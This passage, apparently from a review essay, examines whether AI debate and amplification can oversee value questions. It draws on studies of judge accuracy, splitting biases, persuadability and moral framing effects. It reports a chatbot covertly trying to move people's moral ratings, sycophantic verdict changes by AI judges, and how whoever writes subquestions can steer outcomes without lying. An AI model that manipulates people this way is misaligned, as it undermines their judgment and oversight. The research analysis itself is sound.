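Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem and thought it might limit both debate and amplification. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design, as one attempt to protect honest debaters, but they think a gap in verification remains.

On value questions, people may not know whether an argument contains an error. The physics puzzles had known answers, so any argument for a different answer had to contain a mistake. Suppose a long moral argument leads a hospital committee to a conclusion it dislikes, and nobody can find a faulty step. The argument may contain a hidden mistake, or the committee's original view may have been wrong.

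### Answers that people rate

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) split up a task that has no answer key. A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The people supervising it could judge each piece without reading the rest. Other people, who had read the whole book, rated the final summaries. For about 5% of the books, the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones.

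This shows that splitting can work on a task where success depends partly on what people want. But summarizing a book is an easy case, because readers broadly agree on what a summary is for and can check it against the book. The raters had also read far more than the people who supervised the pieces, which is a good reason to trust their verdict on the whole summary. In a pure value dispute, someone who judges the whole case may know the same facts as someone who adds up the parts. If they reach different verdicts, a third person's rating of the two answers only adds another opinion.

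Jiang and colleagues split up a disagreement instead of a task. Two AI models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise, step or subquestion their disagreement depends on. Either may switch to the other's answer. After at most five turns, a weaker model acts as judge, reading the exchange and giving its own answer. The test used 620 difficult exam questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with debate and 57.0% when the two models gave separate advice.

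The judges themselves contributed little. The two models nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge whose behavior the researchers report in detail accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If q is the chance that a judge picks the right side of an unresolved disagreement, then roughly

judge's accuracy ≈ P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × q.

The models still disagreed in at most 4% of cases, so the judge's own ability, q, hardly mattered. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which model was better could have done slightly better by always following it. With stronger judges, debate did better than the new method.

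Looking for the crux could still help with mixed questions, because it might show that two models disagree only about a cost estimate. If they agree on every fact and differ only in how much weight to give a consideration, that weight is the crux, and the judge has nothing smaller to check. The models might also converge on a weight. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer, and could count them because they had an answer key.

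### A rule for combining the parts

Splitting a question works when the person answering the original question knows, and can apply, a rule that turns right subanswers into a right answer. For counting primes, the rule is addition. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar approach for debates with several lines of evidence. One debater summarizes all the evidence, and the other challenges any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. They say this "works perfectly" when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but that it may not give the right outcome in general. With addition, a wrong total means at least one entry or step of the arithmetic is wrong, so the opponent has something specific to challenge.

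The simplest rule for values is a weighted sum,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an option's score on one consideration and each w is the weight of that consideration. The rule is right only if each weight stays the same whatever the other scores are, and values often break this condition.

Suppose a hospital scores two patients from 0 to 10 on how many years a transplant would add to their lives and on the quality of those years. The first would survive for decades but never regain consciousness, and scores 9 for length and 0 for quality. The second scores 4 on both. Averaging the two scores ranks the first patient higher, 4.5 to 4, but few people would choose that patient, because the value of extra years depends on their quality.

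Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 16, which fixes this case. So a question can still be split when its considerations depend on each other, as long as the person knows how they do. But a helper asked only how much a longer life matters can't give a useful answer without knowing the quality of that life. The person could describe the whole case to the helper, but then the subquestion is hardly smaller than the original. If each of ten considerations can be present or absent, and the weight of each may depend on all the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to judge.

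### How the subquestions can set the weights

Even when a weighted sum is the right rule, the choice of subquestions can change the result. Suppose one organ is available for two patients. Patient A scores 9 for expected benefit and 3 for time already spent waiting. Patient B scores 4 for benefit and 9 for waiting. The decision-maker sees no reason to favor either consideration and weights them equally, so B gets the organ.

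A helper then points out that "benefit" covers both length and quality of life, and suggests scoring them separately. Each patient's two new scores both equal their old benefit score. The person again weights all the parts equally, and now A gets the organ.

| Parts, weighted equally | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the organ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit, waiting | (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 | (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 | B |
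| Length of life, quality of life, waiting | (9 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 7 | (4 + 4 + 9) / 3 ≈ 5.7 | A |

No fact has changed. The split raised the total weight of benefit from a half to two thirds. If v is the weight of benefit, A gets the organ when

9v + 3(1 − v) > 4v + 9(1 − v),

which simplifies to v > 6/11, or about 0.55. A half is below this threshold and two thirds is above it. A helper who preferred B could instead have split waiting into years on the list and years of illness. If those scores also matched the old one, B would win by 7.3 to 5. Whoever writes the subquestions can therefore influence who gets the organ without saying anything false.

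Barnes and Christiano propose meta-debate as a remedy for misleading breakdowns. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given all the subanswers. A debater for B could use this question to object that the new list counts benefit twice. A debater for A could reply that the old list wrongly treated a long life and a good life as the same thing. Meta-debate exposes this dispute, but to settle it the judge has to weigh the whole case, which splitting the question was supposed to make unnecessary.

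### Do people really weight this way?

A careful person might notice the double counting and lower the weights of the two new parts. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) studied whether people do this. Participants weighted the attributes of a decision with three objectives, and the researchers described the same objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail, perhaps because detail brings a consideration to mind. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

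Later experiments found similar effects. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews the research on splitting and reports that every experiment found a difference between split and unsplit weights, in some cases even though the researchers had told participants to avoid it. Most participants were students making hypothetical choices, so the paper also examines 61 real decisions about the environment and energy. Only five had the same number of sub-objectives under each main heading, and the results suggest that the structure of the list of objectives can substantially affect the weights.

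One explanation, proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007), is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the person deciding about the organ thinks benefit should count for half. After the split, equal weights give it two thirds. To get below 6/11, the person has to make at least 73% of the correction from two thirds to half. Someone who makes only half the correction gives benefit a weight of about 0.58, and A still gets the organ.

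Jacobi and Hobbs offer a model for correcting the bias, but correction is harder when splitting affects people differently. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting can either raise or lower an attribute's weight. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue that it is a mistake to infer individual biases from group averages, which tend towards equal weights anyway. If half of a group gives benefit a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, although nobody chose equal weights. In amplification, one person combines the answers, so a correction based on the average could push that person's weights in the wrong direction.

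### Asking for the weights separately

One possible fix is for the person to set the main weights before anyone splits the question. If benefit and waiting each get half the weight, the hospital can then divide benefit's half into a quarter for length and a quarter for quality, and B wins by 6.5 to 6, as before. Some analysts do this by hiding the sub-objectives until people have weighted the main ones.

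This prevents the reversal in the organ example, but someone still has to choose the main headings. In experiments reviewed by Marttunen and colleagues, an objective received more weight when it appeared higher in the list. Making length and quality of life main headings could therefore favor A again. People also seem reluctant to give any main heading a very high or very low weight. If a heading has few parts, each part can then get too much weight, the opposite of the effect Weber and colleagues found.

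A separate question about weights also needs a scale, because asking whether benefit matters more than waiting has no definite meaning until one knows how much of each is at stake. Suppose that ten points for waiting originally stood for ten years, and the hospital changes the scale so that they stand for 20. A's score for waiting falls from 3 to 1.5, and B's falls from 9 to 4.5. With equal weights, A now wins by 5.25 to 4.25. To express the same preference as before, the hospital has to give waiting twice the weight of benefit, which makes B win again by 4.3 to 4. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that people do adjust their weights when the range changes, but less than they should.

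A more careful method is to ask about trade-offs. The hospital could ask how many extra years of waiting would make up for a given loss of benefit, and calculate the weights from the answer. This fixes the scale, but the answers still depend on how the question is asked. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weight three attributes of an apartment. The weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias.

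So better questions can make weights more consistent, which helps anyone who wants to split value questions, but the weights may still be wrong. Marttunen and colleagues point out that when two methods give different weights, nobody can tell which better reflect a person's true opinions. Someone who already firmly believed that benefit should count for half could recognize a shift to two thirds as an error. Someone who forms a view while answering has no earlier weight to compare it with, much like the council member whose priorities depended on whom she heard first.

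A system could report the weight at which the verdict changes instead of asking for an exact weight. In the organ example, the person would only have to decide whether benefit should count for more than about 55% of the total, on the stated scales. That threshold lies between the weight benefit gets when length and quality of life are listed as one consideration and the weight it gets when they are listed as two, so the person still has to choose between the two listings. If B's benefit score were 8 instead of 4, A would win only if benefit counted for more than 86%, so B would get the organ under all the equal-weight splits above.

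## When argument changes a judge's mind: correction or persuasion

A judge who changes their verdict after hearing an argument may have corrected a mistake, or may only have been persuaded by a skilled advocate. Disputed facts are the closest tested case to value disputes because judges already have convictions about them. With disputed facts, however, researchers can still look up the answer and see which happened.

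### Judges with a view of the pandemic

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first called a claim true or false and said how confident they were. The judge then followed three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions, and gave a final answer. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

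Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. After consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A direct test did not establish that the advantage of debate over consultancy was larger for one group than the other (p = 0.13).

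The two groups began with almost the same accuracy (64% and 62% in the debate sessions), which suggests that their general outlook had little effect on their answers. For example, someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim that homemade ones work less well than surgical ones. So these judges had strong convictions about the pandemic but often not about the specific claim they were judging, whereas a moral dispute is usually about the conviction itself.

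### Corrections and losses

A change in accuracy combines two movements. If c is the share of judges who go from wrong to right, and h is the share who go from right to wrong, then

change in accuracy = c − h.

The table separates correction from persuasion for the COVID-19 claims and the little-known science topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. That study collected 507 human judgments across five set-ups, including 92 from ordinary debates and 80 from consultancies. Some of the COVID-19 figures are derived from the published ones by subtraction.

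| Judges | Procedure | Wrong to right (c) | Right to wrong (h) | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 15.5% | 8.6% | +6.9 |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% | −7.5 |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Debate | 17.6% | 10.6% | +6.9 |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% | +5.0 |
| Science topics | Debate | 20.7% | 4.3% | +16.3 |
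| Science topics | Consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% | −2.5 |

Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of judges, but fewer judges gave up a right answer when an opponent was present. That difference accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy.

Without an answer key, researchers could observe only the total share of judges who changed their answer, c + h. On the science topics, this was 25% after a debate and 42.5% after a consultancy. Anyone who took changed answers as a sign of learning would have preferred consultancy, the procedure that did not improve accuracy.

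The COVID-19 study also shows that a lone adviser was more persuasive when right, but still persuaded many judges when wrong. Among judges who disagreed with the adviser, 75% of those with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while 51% of those with the right answer gave it up. Because judges usually began with the right answer, an adviser who disagreed with them was more often wrong than right. Judges in those sessions therefore abandoned more right answers (71) than wrong ones (62).

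Nor is confidence a reliable sign of correction. On the science topics, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% in consultancies, where accuracy did not improve, and only from 58% to 68% in debates, where it did. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the judge's stated probability of being right and o is 1 if they were right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after hearing one adviser they would have done better to claim no knowledge at all.

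One weakness of the science results is that judges in the debate group began ten points below those in the consultancy group, so they had more errors to correct. The debate group finished about nine points higher, but with groups this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Judges who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20.0% to 44.4% after debate, so they were still wrong more often than right.

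### Does a correction reach the next question?

If debate improves a judge's understanding, and not just one answer, the judge should also do better on related questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with 89 judges, who read a debate on one question and then answered another question on the same topic.

One debate was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so restricted an existing market, or funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Afterwards, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The answers to both questions depend on whether supersonic passenger aircraft were ever in service.

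Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the second question after it. The second figure did not differ significantly from chance after correction for the number of tests (p = 1.0), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached when the question stayed the same. But the uncertainty on that comparison is about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the benefit could have carried over almost completely or hardly at all.

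This was also an easy test because the two questions shared a premise, so a judge who learns that Concorde carried paying passengers already has most of the answer to the second question. But a council member still has to decide how much disturbance to accept to prevent a death, even after learning that an injection room would not increase burglaries.

### Minorities that give way

Another way to guard against persuasion is to have several judges discuss the question. In the same study, small groups did this for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Simple voting did about as well. When the researchers put judges into groups of three after the fact, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when they weighted votes by confidence.

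Panels of AI judges gave a more worrying result. The researchers told some judges on each panel to start with a true belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. They then compared judges who were in the minority after the debate.

| Panel | Right minority gave up the right answer | Wrong minority adopted the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
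| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, minority judges with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than those with the wrong one, even though they reported more confidence. This difference in switching was not significant after controlling for confidence (p = 0.22). Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, but the contrast with panels of identical models was clear only for panels of seven. Requiring panels of identical models to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Under that rule, more than half of the minority judges switched, compared with 5% of the majority.

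The human groups showed no such loss, so this may be a problem mainly for AI judges that share a model. It is still a reason not to treat agreement as evidence on a value question. If a panel of AI judges becomes unanimous about who should receive a transplant, the minority may have switched because it heard a better reason or only because it was outnumbered.

### Moral ratings that move either way

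Short conversations with a chatbot can change moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly trying to move their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

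Arguments for strictness and arguments for leniency both shifted participants' ratings. Forty-seven participants returned two weeks later. Among the 26 who had heard arguments for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. All 47 had heard arguments for leniency, and their average rating on those scenarios fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Ratings right after the persuasive conversations did not differ significantly from those at the follow-up, so the experiment is evidence that the shift lasted but not that it grew. Teng and colleagues say the influence strengthened over the two weeks, but they are referring to the standardized effect size.

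The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time, though the researchers report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation for the change. The ratings can't show whether the chatbot improved people's judgment, because they would look the same either way. It may have helped, both when it raised ratings and when it lowered them, if people's first reactions to a one-sentence scenario were exaggerated, but it made their judgment worse if those reactions were sound.

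Related judgments might help distinguish correction from persuasion, since someone who has found a good reason to think an act worse may also want a harsher response to it. Ratings of deserved punishment did not consistently follow the change in moral judgment. They shifted overall just after the conversation, but that shift was gone two weeks later, although participants who had heard arguments for strictness then favored more punishment than they had at first. This could mean that the change in moral judgment was shallow, but the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and people may treat punishment as a separate question.

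Participants also rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested open disagreement in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They gave 130 people two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The sacrifice means diverting the trolley onto another person in the switch version, and pushing a man off a bridge into its path in the footbridge version. After each participant answered, ChatGPT argued against their answer.

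About a third of participants changed sides, 32% in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version. Changing sides meant crossing the middle of a six-point scale, so a one-point shift could be enough. Everyone received a counterargument, so the study didn't measure how many people would have changed sides if they had answered twice without one.

Participants who were less sure of their first answer, or found the question harder, switched more often. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no difference. In the footbridge version, older adults with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were also more likely to switch. This could mean the argument worked best on people less able to evaluate it, but people with higher scores may have considered the objection before they answered.

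Unsure judges were vulnerable on factual questions too. In the COVID-19 study, judges who began with the right answer but low confidence gave it up 41% of the time after hearing a lone adviser and 12% of the time after hearing a debate. For judges with high confidence, the figures were 27% and 13%. Having an opponent helped unsure judges more, and many people facing a moral dilemma are unsure.

In the trolley experiment, the same chatbot could argue either side and win people over. This shows that one-sided argument can move people in both directions, but it doesn't show whether the moral question has better and worse answers. People can be talked out of right answers to factual questions too. Lone advisers persuaded about half of the judges who disagreed with them to give up right answers about COVID-19, even though there is a fact about how well masks work.

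### Unequal advocates in hard legal cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI models of varying quality wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials.

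The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If only the merits of the case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. For a pair of advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, they define the judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The measure is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the measure is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. It doesn't require an answer key, so it can be used on value questions.

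Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. "Stronger" here means only that the advocate won more often.

Such a result is not necessarily bad, because a better advocate may raise a point that the weaker one missed, and a judge should respond to that. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only one difference was significant on its own. The content of the arguments therefore seems to explain some of the result, but not much.

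Human readers did little to help distinguish good arguments from persuasive ones. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, even though the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been responding to qualities that the graduates did not count as strengths.

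These findings may seem to contradict those of Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on factual questions. The two are compatible, because making both debaters better is different from matching a strong one against a weak one. Suppose that having the right answer is worth 100 points on the chess-style rating scale. Between equal debaters, the side with the right answer wins 64% of the time:

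1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64.

An advocate who beats another 90% of the time is about 380 Elo points stronger. If the weaker advocate argues for the right answer, the gap shrinks to 280 points, and the right answer wins only about 17% of the time.

Debate between two copies of the same system should keep the gap in skill between the debaters small. Some gap may remain on value questions, since AI debaters in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues were more persuasive when they defended views they already favored.

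### What a second side can cancel

Suppose an argument moves a judge for two reasons. One is the force its reasons have for that judge, m. The other is a push, s, that comes from fluent writing, confidence or simply being the only voice. If the effects add up, hearing advocates A and B together moves the judge towards A by

(m_A + s_A) − (m_B + s_B).

When both advocates push equally hard, s_A and s_B cancel and only the difference in reasons remains. So a judge whom either advocate could win over alone might still respond mainly to reasons when hearing both. If one advocate is more skilled, part of the push remains. A prejudice that makes the judge take one side's reasons too seriously also remains, because it is part of m.

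Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided argument on the same cases, which provides some evidence on this. The judge models first decided each case from the facts alone, then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite verdict, either on its own or as a reply to their first verdict. The table shows results for four of the 20 judges.

| AI judge | Changed verdict after a one-sided argument | Changed verdict when the argument replied to its first verdict | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest, both sides heard |
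| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet changed its verdict five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its own answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and say that a two-party hearing largely neutralizes it because there is no single user to agree with. That supports the idea that a second side cancels some one-sided influence, but not all of it, since the strongest advocate still beat the weakest 73% of the time before the same judge. The last column records which advocate won, while the other two record whether the judge abandoned its first verdict.

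A low persuadability score can be misleading. GPT-5-nano was the judge least affected by differences between advocates, but a one-sided argument changed its verdict 82% of the time, and swapping the order of the two sides changed it in 58% of the trials that tested this. Such a judge would look impartial on a value question, but GPT-5-nano probably couldn't tell which argument was better and often decided more or less at random.

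The evidence about people is thinner. In the COVID-19 study, an opponent cut the share of mainstream judges who gave up a right answer from 22.9% to 8.6%. This is good evidence that opposing arguments cancel out, but only on factual questions. The moral experiments by Teng and colleagues and Tamura and colleagues used only one-sided argument, so they can't show what would have happened if a second chatbot had replied. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than the AI models in hard legal cases, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

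Even if the debaters' persuasive skills cancelled out perfectly, that would only protect a judge's existing view from a skilled advocate. This protection was valuable on the COVID-19 claims, because judges began with the right answer more than 60% of the time. On a value question, it would preserve the judge's initial view, along with any prejudice behind it.

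## How far order and framing move moral verdicts

There is less reason to protect a judge's initial view if it depends on arbitrary details of presentation, such as case order (which of two similar dilemmas someone judges first) or argument order (which side of a single dispute speaks first). People often call both "order effects", but the rules of a debate set the argument order, while the debaters choose which comparison to raise first, as Alice did when she brought up the life rings. Framing effects occur when different descriptions of the same options lead to different verdicts, and they don't require a sequence.

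### The same two cases in reverse order

The best-known studies of case order use the trolley problem and test people who should be hard to sway. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, one about diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person (Switch) and the other about pushing someone into its path (Push). They rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

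| Group | Switch first | Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialize or have competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order matters because opinions about Push are firmer than opinions about Switch. People who have just condemned Push tend to condemn Switch too, while people who have just approved of Switch still condemn Push. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The same was true for two other kinds of case, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree versus one who hits a child, and someone who snatches away a drowning person's life vest versus someone who fails to offer one.

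Thinking about Push might teach someone something about Switch, so a changed rating isn't necessarily a mistake. A better test is to ask a general question after everyone has read the same cases. The researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same death as a side effect. This is the usual justification for approving of Switch but not Push. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read Switch first, and 46% if they had read Push first. When the order of the drunk-driving cases pushed in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%.

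Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order of the cases swayed some philosophers' verdicts, and they then chose a principle to match. If so, a person's principles and verdicts can be consistent whichever case comes first, as with the invented council member who reached opposite conclusions about the injection room. The researchers' next study replicated the order effect on verdicts about the cases, but not the effect on the doctrine, which 59% of philosophers accepted after reading Switch first and 62% after reading the other case first.

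### Expertise and time to think

The next study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), looked for conditions that would shrink the effects. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. Drop is a version of Push in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This half took about twice as long as the rest.

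Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The scale's neutral point is 4, so changing the order moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad. Order shifted Switch's rating by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for Push and 0.31 for Drop. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. The share who rated Drop and Switch the same rose from 46% to 70%.

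The delay made participants more likely to distinguish between the two cases, but it did not reduce the order effect. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups was less affected by the order. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the cases the same went from 26% to 56% depending on the order, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the subgroups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

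The same participants also answered a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made famous. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody. On average the programs save the same number:

¼ × 800 = 200.

Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble with the first wording and 79% with the second. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%. This framing effect is much larger than the order effects, and 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about effects of this kind.

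David Mandel has proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make it reasonable to choose differently under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because each participant then answered a similar question, about a nuclear accident or the disease, with the opposite wording. On Mandel's account, the wording should have had the same effect on the second question, but the second answers moved towards those that people had given under the first wording.

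In a debate, an opponent can always redescribe the options. If Alice says that her plan will save 200 people, Bob can say that it will leave 600 to die. Participants who had seen both wordings gave answers closer to an even split, so a second description probably weakens the effect of the first. But they had seen the two wordings in different stories, and nobody had argued for either. A verdict halfway between two framing effects is also not obviously better than one produced by a single framing effect.

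### Smaller effects in later tests

Other kinds of framing move moral verdicts less. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five effects in a preregistered experiment. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the swimmers "being saved", others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed", and all of them said whether the man should make the noise.

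The five manipulations together affected both groups, and the effect was somewhat but not significantly larger for laypeople. When scenarios were considered individually, moral philosophers showed a significant effect only in the choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem. Laypeople were also significantly influenced by the wording of the shark scenario. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for the philosophers in some cases, although the shark result would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither group probably showed the alleged bias of judging one's own act differently from someone else's.

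The effects vary a great deal. A philosopher who resists the wording in the shark scenario may still be swayed by the wording of the disease problem, and Horvath and Wiegmann argue that nobody can predict by reflection alone which biases expertise will remove. Evidence from outside philosophy is no more encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which found no significant difference in the size of framing effects between groups of participants, and a later study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing in the disease problem than students were.

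Hiring ethicists as judges or giving judges time to think would therefore not be enough to protect moral debates from these effects. An opposing debater might help. In a debate about Switch, a debater who opposes diverting the boxcar has a reason to discuss Push first, and the opponent could object that this comparison distorts the judge's view. None of these studies included anyone to make that objection, so they don't show whether it would work.

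### The last word in laboratory trials

Evidence on argument order dates from the 1970s, when Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in simulated trials. Diamond and Zeisel described the experiments in a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*.

In one experiment, participants had to decide whether an action was lawful on the basis of 50 short factual statements, 25 pointing each way. The experimenters varied three things:

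- Half of the participants first heard about a series of cases in which the same kind of action had usually been unlawful, which gave them a bias towards conviction.
- Some heard the 25 statements for the defense first, others those for the prosecution.
- Some heard all 50 statements from one presenter. Others heard each side's statements from a separate presenter, as in an adversarial trial.

The side that presented last had more influence, a recency effect. The earlier cases led to more guilty verdicts, as intended, but they had less influence when two opposing presenters divided the statements between them than when a single presenter presented all the statements. This tests adversarial procedure more directly than comparing debate with a one-sided consultant does, because both conditions gave the same facts for both sides. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect opposing presenters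 to be biased and discount what they say, but are less critical of a neutral presenter's statements.

In a related experiment, participants playing lawyers could buy facts about a case and were paid either for helping the judge reach a fair decision or for winning for their client. Those paid to win presented the facts in a more biased way, but less so when the opposing lawyer was also paid to win. When only a quarter of the facts favored their client, lawyers paid to win also bought more facts than those paid to be fair. Both results support debate's premise that an opponent restrains an advocate.

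Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments showed one legal system to be better. Opposing lawyers take part in European trials too, so the laboratory version of the inquisitorial procedure was more extreme than the real one. The participants were college students, and the experimenters had planted the bias themselves, whereas nobody knows how much of a real judge's strong view about drug use is bias.

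Later trials disagree about which position has the advantage. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, kept the structure of a criminal trial but varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and the results pointed to primacy, an advantage for what comes first. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes a mock trial that suggests the opposite. In it, 32% of jurors voted to convict when the evidence of guilt came first and the evidence against it last, compared with 40% when the two were mixed. The researchers had expected jurors who stated a leaning halfway through to stick to it, but found no support for this. If the direction of the effect depends on such details, a developer can't simply give the weaker position to the side expected to be more persuasive, or apply a standard correction for speaking last.

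### Debates between AI models about moral questions

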